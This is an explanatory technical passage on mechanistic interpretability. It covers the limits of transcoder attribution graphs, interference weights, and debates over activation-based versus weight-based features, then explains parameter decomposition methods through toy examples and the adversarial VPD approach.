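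Errors appear in the graph as nodes with outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because nothing explains where they come from. For one representative prompt, 61 per cent of the influence of the input tokens on the output passed through latents rather than ending in errors, compared with 37 per cent for ordinary transcoders. On an unusual prompt, errors can hide nearly all of the computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled capital letters, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to those words.

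Freezing attention leaves a different gap, because the graphs don't explain why a head attends to a particular token. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt" again, and the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction, but not the more interesting fact that the head attended to it because it also followed "Aunt". The graphs also don't explain how the model chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later described a way to explain attention patterns by interactions between pairs of features and add these interactions to the graphs, though one attention pattern may be split across several heads.

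### Whether the replacement computes the same way

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing latents in the original model. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent. This is encouraging, but part of the agreement is expected because, when attention is frozen, a direct arrow describes a fixed linear effect that the intervention nearly has to reproduce. Only effects further along a chain of latents are a meaningful test of the graph.

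In a broader test, researchers made the same change in the model and in its corrected replacement, and compared how the activations responded. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over the following layers, and larger dictionaries were slightly less faithful. Many of the published interventions were coarse. The researchers usually changed groups of latents together, chose the layers where the change had the largest effect, and often had to set latents to negative values because setting them to zero had too little effect.

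Sparsity can itself favour the wrong computation. Suppose an MLP layer has two neurons, ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and outputs their two values. In the training data, the input is always (a, 0) or (0, a), with a between 0 and 1, or else exactly (1, 1). A transcoder can reproduce every output with three latents:

- ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which writes (1, 0)
- ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which writes (0, 1)
- ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which writes (1, 1)

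The transcoder reconstructs the layer's outputs perfectly on the training data with at most one active latent per input, while a faithful copy of the layer needs two on (1, 1). But on the new input (0.5, 0.5), the layer outputs (0.5, 0.5) and the transcoder outputs (0, 0), so the transcoder has learned a different function.

Ordinary transcoders have to match the model after every layer, which limits how far they can diverge from its computation. Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom, because an early latent can write part of a late layer's output directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model that computes logical functions in several known steps. The cross-layer transcoder replaced these deep circuits with sums of shallow ones that matched the model's behaviour but omitted the intermediate steps. The paper also reports evidence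 of this in real language models. Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed the risk. In their chain of Copenhagen latents, some of the latents activated one for Denmark, which then reinforced later Copenhagen latents. If the model does this too, the cross-layer transcoder's shorter graph omits it.

### Interference weights

An attribution graph describes a model's computation on one prompt. To describe the model in general, researchers would like to read its virtual weights, the fixed dot products between the directions latents write and read, as a wiring diagram. Overlapping features make this difficult. If the direction one latent writes overlaps with the direction an unrelated latent reads, the virtual weight between them isn't zero, even if the connection serves no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

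In the pentagon example from the earlier sections, five features share a two-dimensional stream, and a later latent reads along the direction of feature 1. Suppose the useful computation is for the latent to respond strongly to feature 1, weakly to feature 2, and not at all to the others. The virtual weights are the dot products of the five directions with w₁.

| Feature | Useful weight | Virtual weight | Weighted by use |
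|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

The size of a weight doesn't show whether a connection is real or noise. Any cutoff low enough to keep feature 2 also keeps feature 5, which has the same weight, and features 3 and 4, which have much larger weights.

Ameisen and colleagues deal with this by multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how often it matters. To calculate this measure, they average the product of the two latents' values over many texts, then divide by the average value of the later latent. The last column shows the result if the five features are equally common, always have the value 1 and never occur together. Features 3 and 4 drop to zero, because the later latent is never active when they are. Features 2 and 5 remain tied.

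To distinguish the connection from feature 2 from the one from feature 5, we have to know how each affects the model's predictions. Removing the connection from feature 2 would make the predictions worse, while removing the one from feature 5 would improve them. The weighted measure can also remove too much. A strong negative weight may keep the later latent off when it should be off, but the measure gives that weight a value of zero because the latent is off.

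Olah and colleagues trained toy models to see how common the problem is. In a simple model that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recovered them, the real weights were mostly larger than the interference weights. Two models trained from different random starts also had similar real weights but different interference weights. When they trained a model with 128 features in 16 dimensions to compute new combinations of its inputs, the real and interference weights overlapped heavily in size. They describe the work as very preliminary, but think interference may be the main obstacle to describing a whole model's computation.

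Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found clear cases of interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promoted "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training data, so the weight could only make predictions on that data worse. A bad dictionary can't explain this weight, because it connects a token directly to an output and involves no latents.

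Turner and colleagues then replaced the MLP with a transcoder plus its error and wrote out all the virtual weights. This expanded 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. Weights of every magnitude included both helpful and harmful ones. Removing the 70 per cent of weights with the least estimated effect on the output raised the prediction loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 per cent raised it by less than 0.1 nats.

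The remaining weights were still far too many to read. In a random sample, 48 per cent of the weights helped the predictions on average, which would mean well over a hundred million helpful weights in a one-layer model. About 2.4 per cent of the weights accounted for 90 per cent of the total benefit, but even those outnumber the original model's parameters. Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference isn't enough, and that researchers probably need better units than tokens and transcoder latents.

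They also point out that parameter decomposition will have the same problem. Its components read from and write to the same crowded residual stream, so the products of their directions will also include interference. Interference is therefore a weak argument for decomposing weights instead of activations.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

A more fundamental objection is that activations alone may not determine the right features. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, distinguish features of the activations, which help describe how the activations are distributed, from features of the model, which its computation uses. They wrote the post at Apollo Research, which was already trying to decompose weights. It gives four ways in which the two kinds of feature can differ:

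- *Structure that the model ignores.* Suppose a model receives two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but treats them as independent. The activations still contain the curve, and a dictionary may spend many latents describing it.
- *The wrong divisions.* A dictionary might divide a curve into 500 short segments, while the model uses 100 directions that follow some parts of the curve closely and others only roughly.
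- *The wrong combinations.* Because of composition, a dictionary may have a latent for "red square" while later layers read colour and shape separately. The reverse can happen too, because nothing forces a model to use whichever set of features is sparsest.
- *By-products of a calculation.* A model may need several neurons to compute one function, but later layers use only one combination of them.

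The last problem occurs even with two neurons. Suppose a layer computes the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The hidden activation is (x, 0) when x is positive and (0, −x) when it is negative. A sparse autoencoder would find two latents, "positive" and "negative", and would reconstruct every activation perfectly. But the next layer uses only the sum, along the direction (1, 1). The output weights specify that direction, and nothing in the hidden activations singles it out. In this example we could look at the weights, but Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that this gets much harder if a layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 functions at once, each spread over ten neurons.

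According to Shi and colleagues' survey, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) also discusses limitations of sparse dictionary learning. Bushnaq, one of its co-authors, later made a related objection to transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the mismatch between a model and its replacement makes it hard to predict how the model will behave on data unlike the data used to study it. The example with the input (0.5, 0.5) shows how this could happen.

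### Replies to the objection

Several commenters on Chughtai and Bushnaq's post defended activation methods. One suggested intervention tests. If removing a direction doesn't change the model's output, the direction may reflect structure found only in the data. If changing the direction has the expected effect, the model probably uses it. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that such tests give some evidence, but asked how they could distinguish a true feature from a direction merely close to one, since both would have similar effects.

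Another commenter argued that a dictionary can be useful even if it divides concepts differently from the model. If latents for "red square" and "red circle" cover every red object, researchers can work out what "red" does from their combined effects. The authors replied that this defence would also justify using individual neurons, since neurons describe the activations perfectly and every feature is some combination of them. If researchers must study the later computation to find the right combinations, the dictionary alone isn't enough. This seems right, but "red square" is a far better starting point for a person than a list of thousands of neuron values.

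"Activation space interpretability may be doomed" concedes that its argument isn't decisive, hence the "may be". Its objection is also narrower than the title suggests. It defines activation space interpretability as explaining each layer's inputs and outputs in isolation, and counts transcoders among the methods that use more information. It calls transcoders a step in the right direction, but accepts that ordinary versions share several of the problems. For example, if an MLP layer only rotates a curve that the model otherwise ignores, a transcoder would still cut the curve into segments and predict each rotated segment separately.

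A mixture of linear transforms might handle that case better. It has many units, only a few of which are active at a time, and each applies a whole matrix to the input, whereas a latent writes a single direction. One matrix can rotate an entire curve. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues) describes preliminary work on the idea at Anthropic. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) presents a closely related method, which expands an MLP layer into tens of thousands of linear sublayers. At a given level of sparsity, it imitated the original layer significantly more accurately than transcoders did, and its units were about as interpretable. But the replacement still has a different form from the original layer, so better accuracy doesn't guarantee that it computes the same way.

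Researchers can also train the replacement to have few connections between latents. *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* reports that the resulting latents and connections were often interpretable. But in some cases, feature splitting prevented the dictionary from finding the direction that mattered for the computation, as we would expect from Bushnaq's argument.

A different reply is that weights can show how a model uses its features, but researchers still need data to find out what the features mean. One commenter gave the example of a classifier that separates A from B. Even if we understood its weights completely, we couldn't tell whether it was safe without knowing what A and B were, and to learn that we would have to look at the inputs and activations.

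### Whether mechanisms add up

Parameter decomposition assumes that a model's weights are a sum of separate mechanisms. Olah and colleagues doubt that this is always true. A model that stores two features in one number, h = f₁ − f₂, can double both with a single weight of 2.

Suppose we write a separate mechanism for each feature. The one for f₁ reads the direction 1 and writes 2, which gives a weight of 1 × 2 = 2. The one for f₂ reads the direction −1 and writes −2, which gives a weight of (−1) × (−2) = 2. Their sum is 4, but the model's weight is 2. This single weight fully implements both mechanisms, so they combine more like a maximum than a sum.

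We could instead count the weight as a single mechanism that doubles whatever is stored in h. Olah and colleagues accept that this is natural here, but less so when features overlap at other angles and share their weights only partly. They give no simple example of partial sharing, and it is unclear how common it is in language models. If a decomposition split the weight of 2 into two equal pieces, it would need both pieces whenever either feature was present, so the split wouldn't make the description sparser.

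## How weights are split into sparsely used components

A language model probably doesn't need all of its weights for every text. Whatever weights it uses to close brackets in code should make little difference when it processes a recipe. Parameter decomposition relies on this assumption when it splits the weights into components.

All of a model's weights, listed in order, form one long vector. A component is another vector of the same length, so it is a full set of weights for the same network, although most of its entries may be zero. Ablating a component means subtracting it from the model's weights, and partly ablating it means subtracting a fraction of it.

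### Four requirements

Bushnaq and colleagues, who decomposed the small language model described earlier, look for components that meet four requirements:

- The components add up to the model's weights.
- On any input, the model needs as few components as possible.
- Each component is simple, which in practice means that its matrices have low rank.
- On any input, researchers can ablate the unneeded components in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output.

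Each requirement rules out some useless decompositions. Without the first, the components could describe a different network that gives the same outputs. Without the second, any split into rank-one matrices would qualify. Without the third, the whole model could count as one component.

The fourth requirement is stricter than a test that ablates all the supposedly unneeded components at once. Suppose component A raises the output by 1 and component B lowers it by 1. Ablating both leaves the output unchanged, so both would count as unneeded in that test. But ablating only one changes the output, so under the fourth requirement the model needs both.

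Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, describe a decomposition that passes the weaker test but reveals nothing about the model. It consists of a large set of expert networks, each good at one task and unrelated to how the model works, plus one component equal to the model's weights minus the sum of the experts. It passes because the components add up to the model's weights and one expert is enough for each task.

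### A matrix that changes nothing

The three directions in a plane from the earlier examples, w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), illustrate the requirements. Each text contains one of the three features. The layer multiplies its input by the identity matrix, so it returns the input unchanged. A sparse autoencoder trained on the layer's output would find three directions.

We might therefore try three components, each of which reads one of the directions and writes the same direction. If a text contains only the first feature, the first component returns w₁, so one component is enough. But the three matrices don't add up to the identity:

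w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + w₃w₃ᵀ = 1.5 × identity

With all three components on, the output is 1.5 times what it should be. We can correct the sum by adding a fourth component equal to −0.5 times the identity, which is a small version of the cheat with the expert networks. The first component alone now gives the right output, and so do all four together. But ablating only the fourth component gives 1.5w₁, which violates the fourth requirement, so the decomposition fails.

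Shrinking the three components by a third also corrects the sum without adding a fourth. The first component then returns only two thirds of w₁, and the other two supply the rest, so every text needs all three.

Two rank-one pieces are enough to make up the identity, and they can be chosen in many ways. A piece is unneeded on a text only if the text's feature is at right angles to the piece's reading direction. In this example, that holds for at most one feature per piece, so under the best split two of the features need only one piece each and the third needs both. With ten features in the plane, none directly opposite another, at least eight would need both. Because the two pieces would then nearly always be needed together, and the choice of split would be largely arbitrary, it makes sense to group them into one component of rank two.

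If a layer leaves all its input features unchanged, a sparse autoencoder lists those features, while parameter decomposition finds the single operation that the layer applies to all of them.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun and colleagues turned these ideas into a training method called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It starts with random components and improves them over many batches of inputs.

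For each input, the method first estimates how much each component matters. It calculates the gradient of each output, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on that output. The dot product of this gradient with a component estimates the effect of ablating the component. The component's score, or attribution, is the root mean square of these estimates over all the outputs. Testing every combination of ablations instead would be far too slow, since 100 components have about 10³⁰ combinations.

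The method then adds up the components with the highest scores and runs the network with this sum as its weights. As in a BatchTopK autoencoder, researchers fix the average number of components per input. Training adjusts the components to reduce three losses:

- The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the sum of all the components and the model's weights.
- The minimality loss is the difference between the output of the selected components and the model's output. In some experiments, it also covers activations inside the network.
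- The simplicity loss penalises the rank of the selected components.

A matrix's rank is its number of nonzero singular values, which changes only in jumps and so gives no useful gradient. The simplicity loss therefore raises each singular value to a power of at most one and sums the results. With a power of one half, a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has a loss of 2. A rank-one matrix with the same Frobenius norm has one nonzero singular value, 1.41, and a loss of 1.19.

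The losses approximate the length of a description of what the network does on one input. If there are C components, it takes log₂ C bits to name each one the network uses, plus α bits for each unit of its rank:

cost of a component in use = log₂ C + α × rank

With 1,024 components and α = 10, a rank-one component takes 20 bits and a rank-two component takes 30. Two rank-one components that the network always uses together would take 40 bits, so merging them saves 10. But if the network uses the second in fewer than half of the cases where it uses the first, and never without it, keeping them separate takes fewer bits on average. If α were zero, everything would merge into one component, while a very large α would keep every component at rank one. The number of mechanisms therefore depends partly on a setting that researchers choose, as the number of latents does in a sparse autoencoder.

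### Causal importance and random masks

Attribution-based decomposition was impractical for language models because each component could be as large as the network itself, and because the results depended heavily on how many components researchers chose to keep per input. Nobody would know the right number for a real model.

The gradient-based scores could also be wrong. Suppose a network's output equals its weight, capped at 1, and the weight is 2. A slightly smaller weight would leave the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the component gets a score of zero. But ablating the component would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

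Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the large components with rank-one subcomponents of individual weight matrices:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

Subcomponent c reads from the direction V_c and writes to the direction U_c. In one toy network described below, the two decomposed matrices together contain 100,000 weights, while a subcomponent of one of them has only 1,050 numbers. Each subcomponent already has rank one, so the method no longer needs a simplicity loss.

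It also replaces the gradient-based scores with a learned score called causal importance. Each subcomponent has its own small neural network, which takes the dot product of V_c with the incoming activations and outputs a number g between 0 and 1. If g is 0, researchers should be able to ablate the subcomponent by any amount on the current input, while if g is 1, they shouldn't ablate it at all.

During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask m:

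m = g + (1 − g)r

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.6. Over many draws of r, the mask varies between 0.2 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays fully on, and one with g = 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1.

The method runs the network with the masked subcomponents and penalises any difference from the original output. A second version of this loss masks one matrix at a time, which makes training less noisy. The faithfulness loss keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights, and another loss penalises large values of g. If g is too low for a subcomponent the network needs, some masks will weaken it and change the output, so training raises g or changes the subcomponents.

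The cheat in the three-direction example fails this test. Suppose a text contains only the first feature, and the other three components have g = 0. The masked output is correct on average, but the masks vary independently, so a typical output is wrong by about a quarter of the feature's strength. This error pushes training toward a different split.

Random masks are still a weak test of every combination. Suppose 100 subcomponents have g = 0, and half of them raise an output by 0.01 while the other half lower it by 0.01. Random masks typically change the output by only about 0.03, because most of the effects cancel. Keeping the first half and ablating the second would change the output by 0.5. The later method that Bushnaq and colleagues used on a language model therefore also searches for the most damaging masks.

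With the stochastic method, researchers do not have to choose the number of active components in advance. They still have to choose the strength of the penalty on g, but the results are less sensitive to that choice. The method also avoids the shrinkage that affected attribution-based components, because it penalises a subcomponent's importance rather than its size. If g falls to 0.95, some masks weaken the subcomponent by up to 5 per cent, but its weights need not shrink.

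Each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so researchers have to group subcomponents to describe an operation that has a higher rank or spans several layers. Grouping them was easy in the toy tests because the researchers knew what to look for.

In the same year, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey tried a different method, local loss landscape decomposition. It takes gradients of a loss that compares the network's output with a baseline output, then looks for low-rank directions in weight space so that each gradient can be reconstructed from only a few of them. A gradient describes only small changes to the weights, whereas the stochastic method directly tests large ones.

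### Tests on toy networks

The first tests used networks like those in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which compute ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The expected decomposition has one component per column of W, because a column isn't needed when its feature is absent. Bushnaq and colleagues tested both these networks and more difficult ones.

| Toy network | Attribution-based method | Stochastic method |
|---|---|---|
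| 5 features in 2 dimensions | Correct directions, but about 11% too short | Correct directions, within 1% of the right length |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | Correct directions, but about 6% too short | Correct directions, within 1% of the right length |
| The same two networks with an identity matrix in the middle | Failed | Found the feature directions and split the identity into 2 or 10 pieces that work together |
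| 100 functions, 50 neurons in one layer | Found a component for each function, but some also partly computed another | Found one input piece per function |
| 100 functions, 25 neurons in each of two layers | Found the functions, with more mixed components | Found input pieces for each function in both layers |
| 102 functions, 17 neurons in each of three layers | Struggled with networks this deep | Found input pieces for each function in all three layers |

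Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, would fail the first test because it can find only as many pieces as the matrix's rank. Even on this network, with five features in two dimensions, the attribution-based method worked only after the researchers calculated the attributions from the components instead of the original network. They thought interference was especially strong in such a small space.

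Braun and colleagues designed the one- and two-layer networks with 100 functions to test what they called compressed computation, and Bushnaq and colleagues added the three-layer one. Each network receives 100 or 102 numbers, most zero, and has to return x + ReLU(x) for each number x. It has half as many neurons as functions, so it can't dedicate a neuron to each function. A fixed random direction represents each input in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, which the MLP layers read from and add their outputs to.

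To test the one-layer decomposition, Braun and colleagues ablated half the components at random. The error rose only slightly when this left the components for the active inputs in place, but rose sharply when it removed any of them. Some components also implemented part of another function, so ablating them caused larger errors when that function's input was active.

On average, one input was active at a time, but the researchers kept an average of 1.28 components so that there would almost always be enough. This often left spare components, and the method spread some functions over several components. Reducing the average to 1 fixed much of this, but more components then computed two functions each.

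The two methods gave different results for the matrix that writes the neurons' outputs back to the stream. The attribution-based method split it into roughly one piece per function. The stochastic method found 50 pieces that the network used together on nearly every input, so Bushnaq and colleagues interpreted them as one component of rank 50. They think the attribution-based result was an error caused by keeping the wrong number of components.

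They are probably right, because the stochastic decomposition matched the original network more closely. But they also say they hadn't known in advance which answer was correct, so this part of the test didn't recover a known mechanism. When they set the penalty on causal importance too high, the stochastic method also split this matrix into about one piece per function. Its reconstruction error was higher then, which suggests that this error could help researchers notice the problem.

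In the two- and three-layer networks, the stochastic method found the input pieces for each function separately in each layer. The output matrices again acted as one large component, now spread across the layers. These results varied with the random starting weights.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) uses the one-layer network to test a version of the method that needs less training. When trained only on inputs 5, 10 and 15, the decomposition recovered exactly the three corresponding pieces of the input matrix. It took about 500 training steps, compared with about 2,500 for the full decomposition. This could help researchers who are interested in only a few of a model's operations.

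### Whether the method only returns whole matrices

One reader of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* objected that the method seemed to find the directions of a matrix's inputs when they are linearly independent, and otherwise to return the whole matrix. The one-layer network seemed to confirm this. Its 100 inputs are linearly independent in 1,000 dimensions, and the method found 100 input pieces. Its 50 neurons have to represent 100 functions, and the method did not split the matrix after them. The method therefore seemed to reveal nothing where superposition makes a matrix hard to interpret.

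The second answer can be correct, as it is for the identity matrix. If a layer treats all three features the same way, dividing its weights by feature would imply differences that don't exist.

The method can also find more components than the matrix's rank if a nonlinear function follows the matrix. In the earlier examples, the ReLU readout's matrix has rows w₁, w₂ and w₃. Its rank is two, but we can split it into three components, one for each row, that add up to the matrix exactly.

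If a text contains only the first feature, the three dot products are 1, −½ and −½. Fully or partly ablating the second and third components only moves the negative values toward zero, so the ReLU still returns 0 for both. The network therefore needs only the first component for this text, even though the feature directions overlap. This happens in the first toy networks because they use W a second time to read the features just before a ReLU.

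One of the researchers replied with the same general point and reported a very preliminary result from a tiny language model, in which one matrix had far more active subcomponents than rows or columns. But he expects the method to leave many MLP output matrices whole, because writing each function's result back through a separate piece would add a lot of noise. He thinks real networks mostly use such a matrix as one linear map.

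If the matrix acts as one map, it has no separate output pieces that show what the layer writes for each function. To find out what the layer writes, researchers would have to apply the whole matrix to each function's pattern of neuron activations, so they would still need to identify those patterns.

### Computing in superposition

A network computes in superposition if it evaluates more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Adler and Shavit's *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* proves how large such a network must be for a broad class of tasks, including logical operations on pairs of features. To compute m results, a network needs at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons and m log m weights.

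For 10,000 results, setting the unknown constants to one gives about 300 neurons and 92,000 weights. A network can therefore compute far more functions than it has neurons, but by this bound it can't compute more than it has weights. This matters for parameter decomposition, which assumes that the weights are a sum of separate mechanisms.

The compressed-computation network had lower error than a simple solution that computes 50 functions perfectly and ignores the rest, so it seemed to be a trained example of computing in superposition. Braun and colleagues suspected that it might work differently, and they chose the name "compressed computation" partly to avoid confusion.

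Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the advantage came from the random input directions. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.03 or −0.03, so the inputs interfere slightly. The MLP layer can lower its error by correcting this interference. Its task is equivalent to producing

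y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M describes how the inputs mix.

Without M, the network no longer did better than the simple solution on sparse inputs. The simple solution ignores half of the functions. An active input is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, so each ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6, and the average over all functions is 1/12, or about 0.083.

The network's advantage grew with the amount of mixing, up to a point. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing and continued training the network, its error immediately returned to that of the simple solution. A hand-built network based only on M also beat the simple solution, but by less than the trained network did. These results are strong evidence that the trained network was mostly using the interference.

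The components that Braun and colleagues found may still describe the network's weights correctly. But they didn't show that the network gained its advantage by correcting interference, which Bhagat and colleagues discovered by changing the training task. So even a decomposition with one clear component per input can leave out what the computation is for. The researcher who replied to the objection also agreed that the network was a less useful test than they had hoped.

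In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) made a similar network use superposition. They removed the residual connection, which removes M, and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of its errors instead of the square.

Penalizing the fourth power of the error favors spreading errors over all the functions. Suppose half of the functions have an error of 1 and the rest have none. The average squared error is 0.5, the same as if every function had an error of 0.71. But the average fourth power is 0.5 when half of the functions have all the error, and 0.25 when the error is spread evenly.

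With the squared error, the network learned only 50 of the 100 functions. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 1/28 of the simple solution's. Each input activated its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron was active for 10 to 12 inputs.

To check this account, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the neuron activations produced by one input and moved them to the neurons of another. The output matrix then gave its largest output for the second input in every pair they tested. The solution resembles one that Hänni and colleagues proposed in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, but here the network learned it during training.

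This network would be a better test of parameter decomposition, because its function is clear and researchers largely understand how it works. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use it this way, but their paper reports no such test. The earlier toy tests support the claim that the stochastic method can separate stored features and the weights that read individual inputs, but they are weaker evidence that it can separate functions a network computes in superposition.

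### Mechanisms and features

Braun and colleagues use the term "mechanisms" for components that meet their requirements, and describe them as steps in the network's algorithm. A feature is a property the network represents, while a mechanism is something it does. In the identity example, three features pass through one mechanism. One feature can also activate several mechanisms in different layers.

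One proposal is to define features by the mechanisms they activate. "Cat or car" would then count as a feature only if the network had weights that process cats and cars together. This definition doesn't depend on whether people understand a feature, and it allows features to have several dimensions.

The definition might also prevent feature splitting. In the earlier example of a layer that rotates a curve, a transcoder can keep adding latents for smaller segments of the curve. Adding more components to a parameter decomposition gains nothing, because they must still add up to the rotation, and two rank-one pieces are enough for a rotation in a plane. The toy networks with an identity matrix support this argument. The researchers allowed 20 subcomponents for the smaller network's identity matrix, but only two ended up with a significant size.

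But this definition of a feature is only as clear as the definition of a mechanism, and the value of α still affects whether two pieces count as one mechanism or two. The attribution-based method also measures simplicity by rank within each layer, so a calculation spread over two layers can have a higher total rank, and appear more complicated, than the same calculation done in one. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* notes a similar bias in its own method. Parameter decomposition makes the choice of dictionary size less arbitrary, but researchers still have to decide how finely to divide the computation.

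## Parameter decomposition of a whole small language model

Researchers don't know in advance which components a language model should have, so they can't compare a decomposition with the expected components as they did for toy networks. Instead, they have to ablate parts of the decomposition and check the model's predictions. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed every weight matrix in the four-layer model described earlier, except the embedding tables, and tested the result this way. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps the rank-one subcomponents, causal importance scores and random masks of the stochastic method. It adds a search for the most damaging masks and a penalty on subcomponents that the model uses often.

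### Why random masks were not enough

The masks have to rule out a more extreme version of the earlier cheat with expert networks. Instead of an expert for each task, we invent a component for each text in the training data, with a causal importance of 1 on its own text and 0 on all others. As before, a final component makes up the difference from the model's weights. The result is only a lookup table, and we learn nothing from it about a new text.

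Suppose we leave the second text's component switched on while the model reads the first text. That component has an importance of 0 on the first text, so leaving it on should make no difference. But nobody fitted the sum of the two components to anything, so the output will probably be wrong. The lookup table therefore fails the requirement that researchers can ablate unneeded components in any combination.

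The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains one text and another set explains a second, the model should handle both texts correctly with both sets switched on. Researchers could then build up from explaining single texts to explaining a task such as closing brackets, and eventually the whole model.

Random masks would also expose the lookup table, but they can miss rarer failures. Suppose ten unimportant subcomponents spoil the output only when their masks are all below 0.1. Random masks between 0 and 1 meet this condition once in ten billion tries on average, or about once over the 13 billion token positions in VPD's training run.

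Independent random masks also almost never switch off most of the unimportant subcomponents at once. With thousands of these subcomponents, about half of their total strength nearly always remains. A control run without the adversarial search did much worse when the unimportant subcomponents were almost fully off. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with random masks alone, they could find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random.

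### Searching for the most damaging masks

As in the stochastic method, each mask depends on the subcomponent's causal importance g and a number r between 0 and 1. VPD still tries random values of r, but it also searches for harmful ones using projected gradient ascent. The search runs the model with the masked weights and measures the KL divergence between its predictions and the original model's. It then calculates how the divergence changes with each r, moves every r in the direction that increases the divergence, and resets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.

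Subcomponents with g = 1 stay fully on, so the search can only change those that supposedly matter less. Any damage the search finds affects training in the same way as damage from random masks.

During training, the search carries its values of r over from one batch of texts to the next and updates them three times per batch, because starting a new search for every batch would be slow. To evaluate the finished decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues start a new search on each batch, take more steps, and use the same values of r for every text in the batch.

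Sharing the values makes it harder for the search to exploit noise. In the earlier example of 100 unimportant subcomponents whose small effects cancel, ablating only the half that lowered the output raised it by 0.5. If the same half lowers the output on every text, the decomposition has a real flaw. But if the signs vary at random between texts, as we might expect from interference, the search would have to ablate a different half for each text to get the same effect. With 64 texts, the best shared choice raises the output by only about 0.05 on average.

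This restriction fits how researchers would use a decomposition. Someone who ablates the subcomponents for biology wants the model to behave as before on other subjects. They are unlikely to accidentally choose a combination that matches the noise in one text.

### The five losses

VPD adds five losses, each multiplied by a fixed weight.

| Loss | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changed predictions under the most damaging masks found | 0.5 |
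| Stochastic reconstruction | Changed predictions under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | High causal importance scores | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | High scores for subcomponents that the model uses often | 0.0001 |
| Remainder size | Weights that the subcomponents leave out | 10,000,000 |

The losses have different units, so their weights don't show which losses matter most. Random masks remain useful because they keep training from stalling early on and from concentrating too much on the worst cases.

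The remainder is the difference between a weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. Its causal importance is always 0, so the search can mask it like any other unimportant part. This makes the decomposition less likely to leave necessary weights in the remainder, as the lookup table did with its final component.

The importance loss sums gᵖ over all subcomponents and positions, where g is a subcomponent's importance score at a position. During training, p falls from 2 to 0.4, so a score of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the loss at the start but about 0.4 at the end. A score of 1 adds 1 throughout. Because low scores are penalized relatively more by the end, training pushes the scores of marginal subcomponents to 0.

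The frequency loss is included because even a rank-one matrix can be used in several computations. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, one when the dot product with the read direction was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. They also describe a theoretical network that fits 64 circuits into layers of 21 neurons by having groups of eight circuits share neurons. The eight matrices in each group add up to a single rank-one matrix. The importance loss does not favor splitting this matrix, because the model needs one subcomponent each time whether or not the matrix is split.

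If s is a subcomponent's total importance over a batch, the frequency loss is proportional to s × log₂(1 + s). For a subcomponent that the model uses at 1,000 positions, this is 1,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 9,970. If we split it into two that the model uses at 500 positions each, the total is 2 × 500 × log₂(501), or about 8,970. The split doesn't change the importance loss, so it lowers the sum of the two losses. The researchers found the formula largely by trial and error and aren't confident that it is the best choice.

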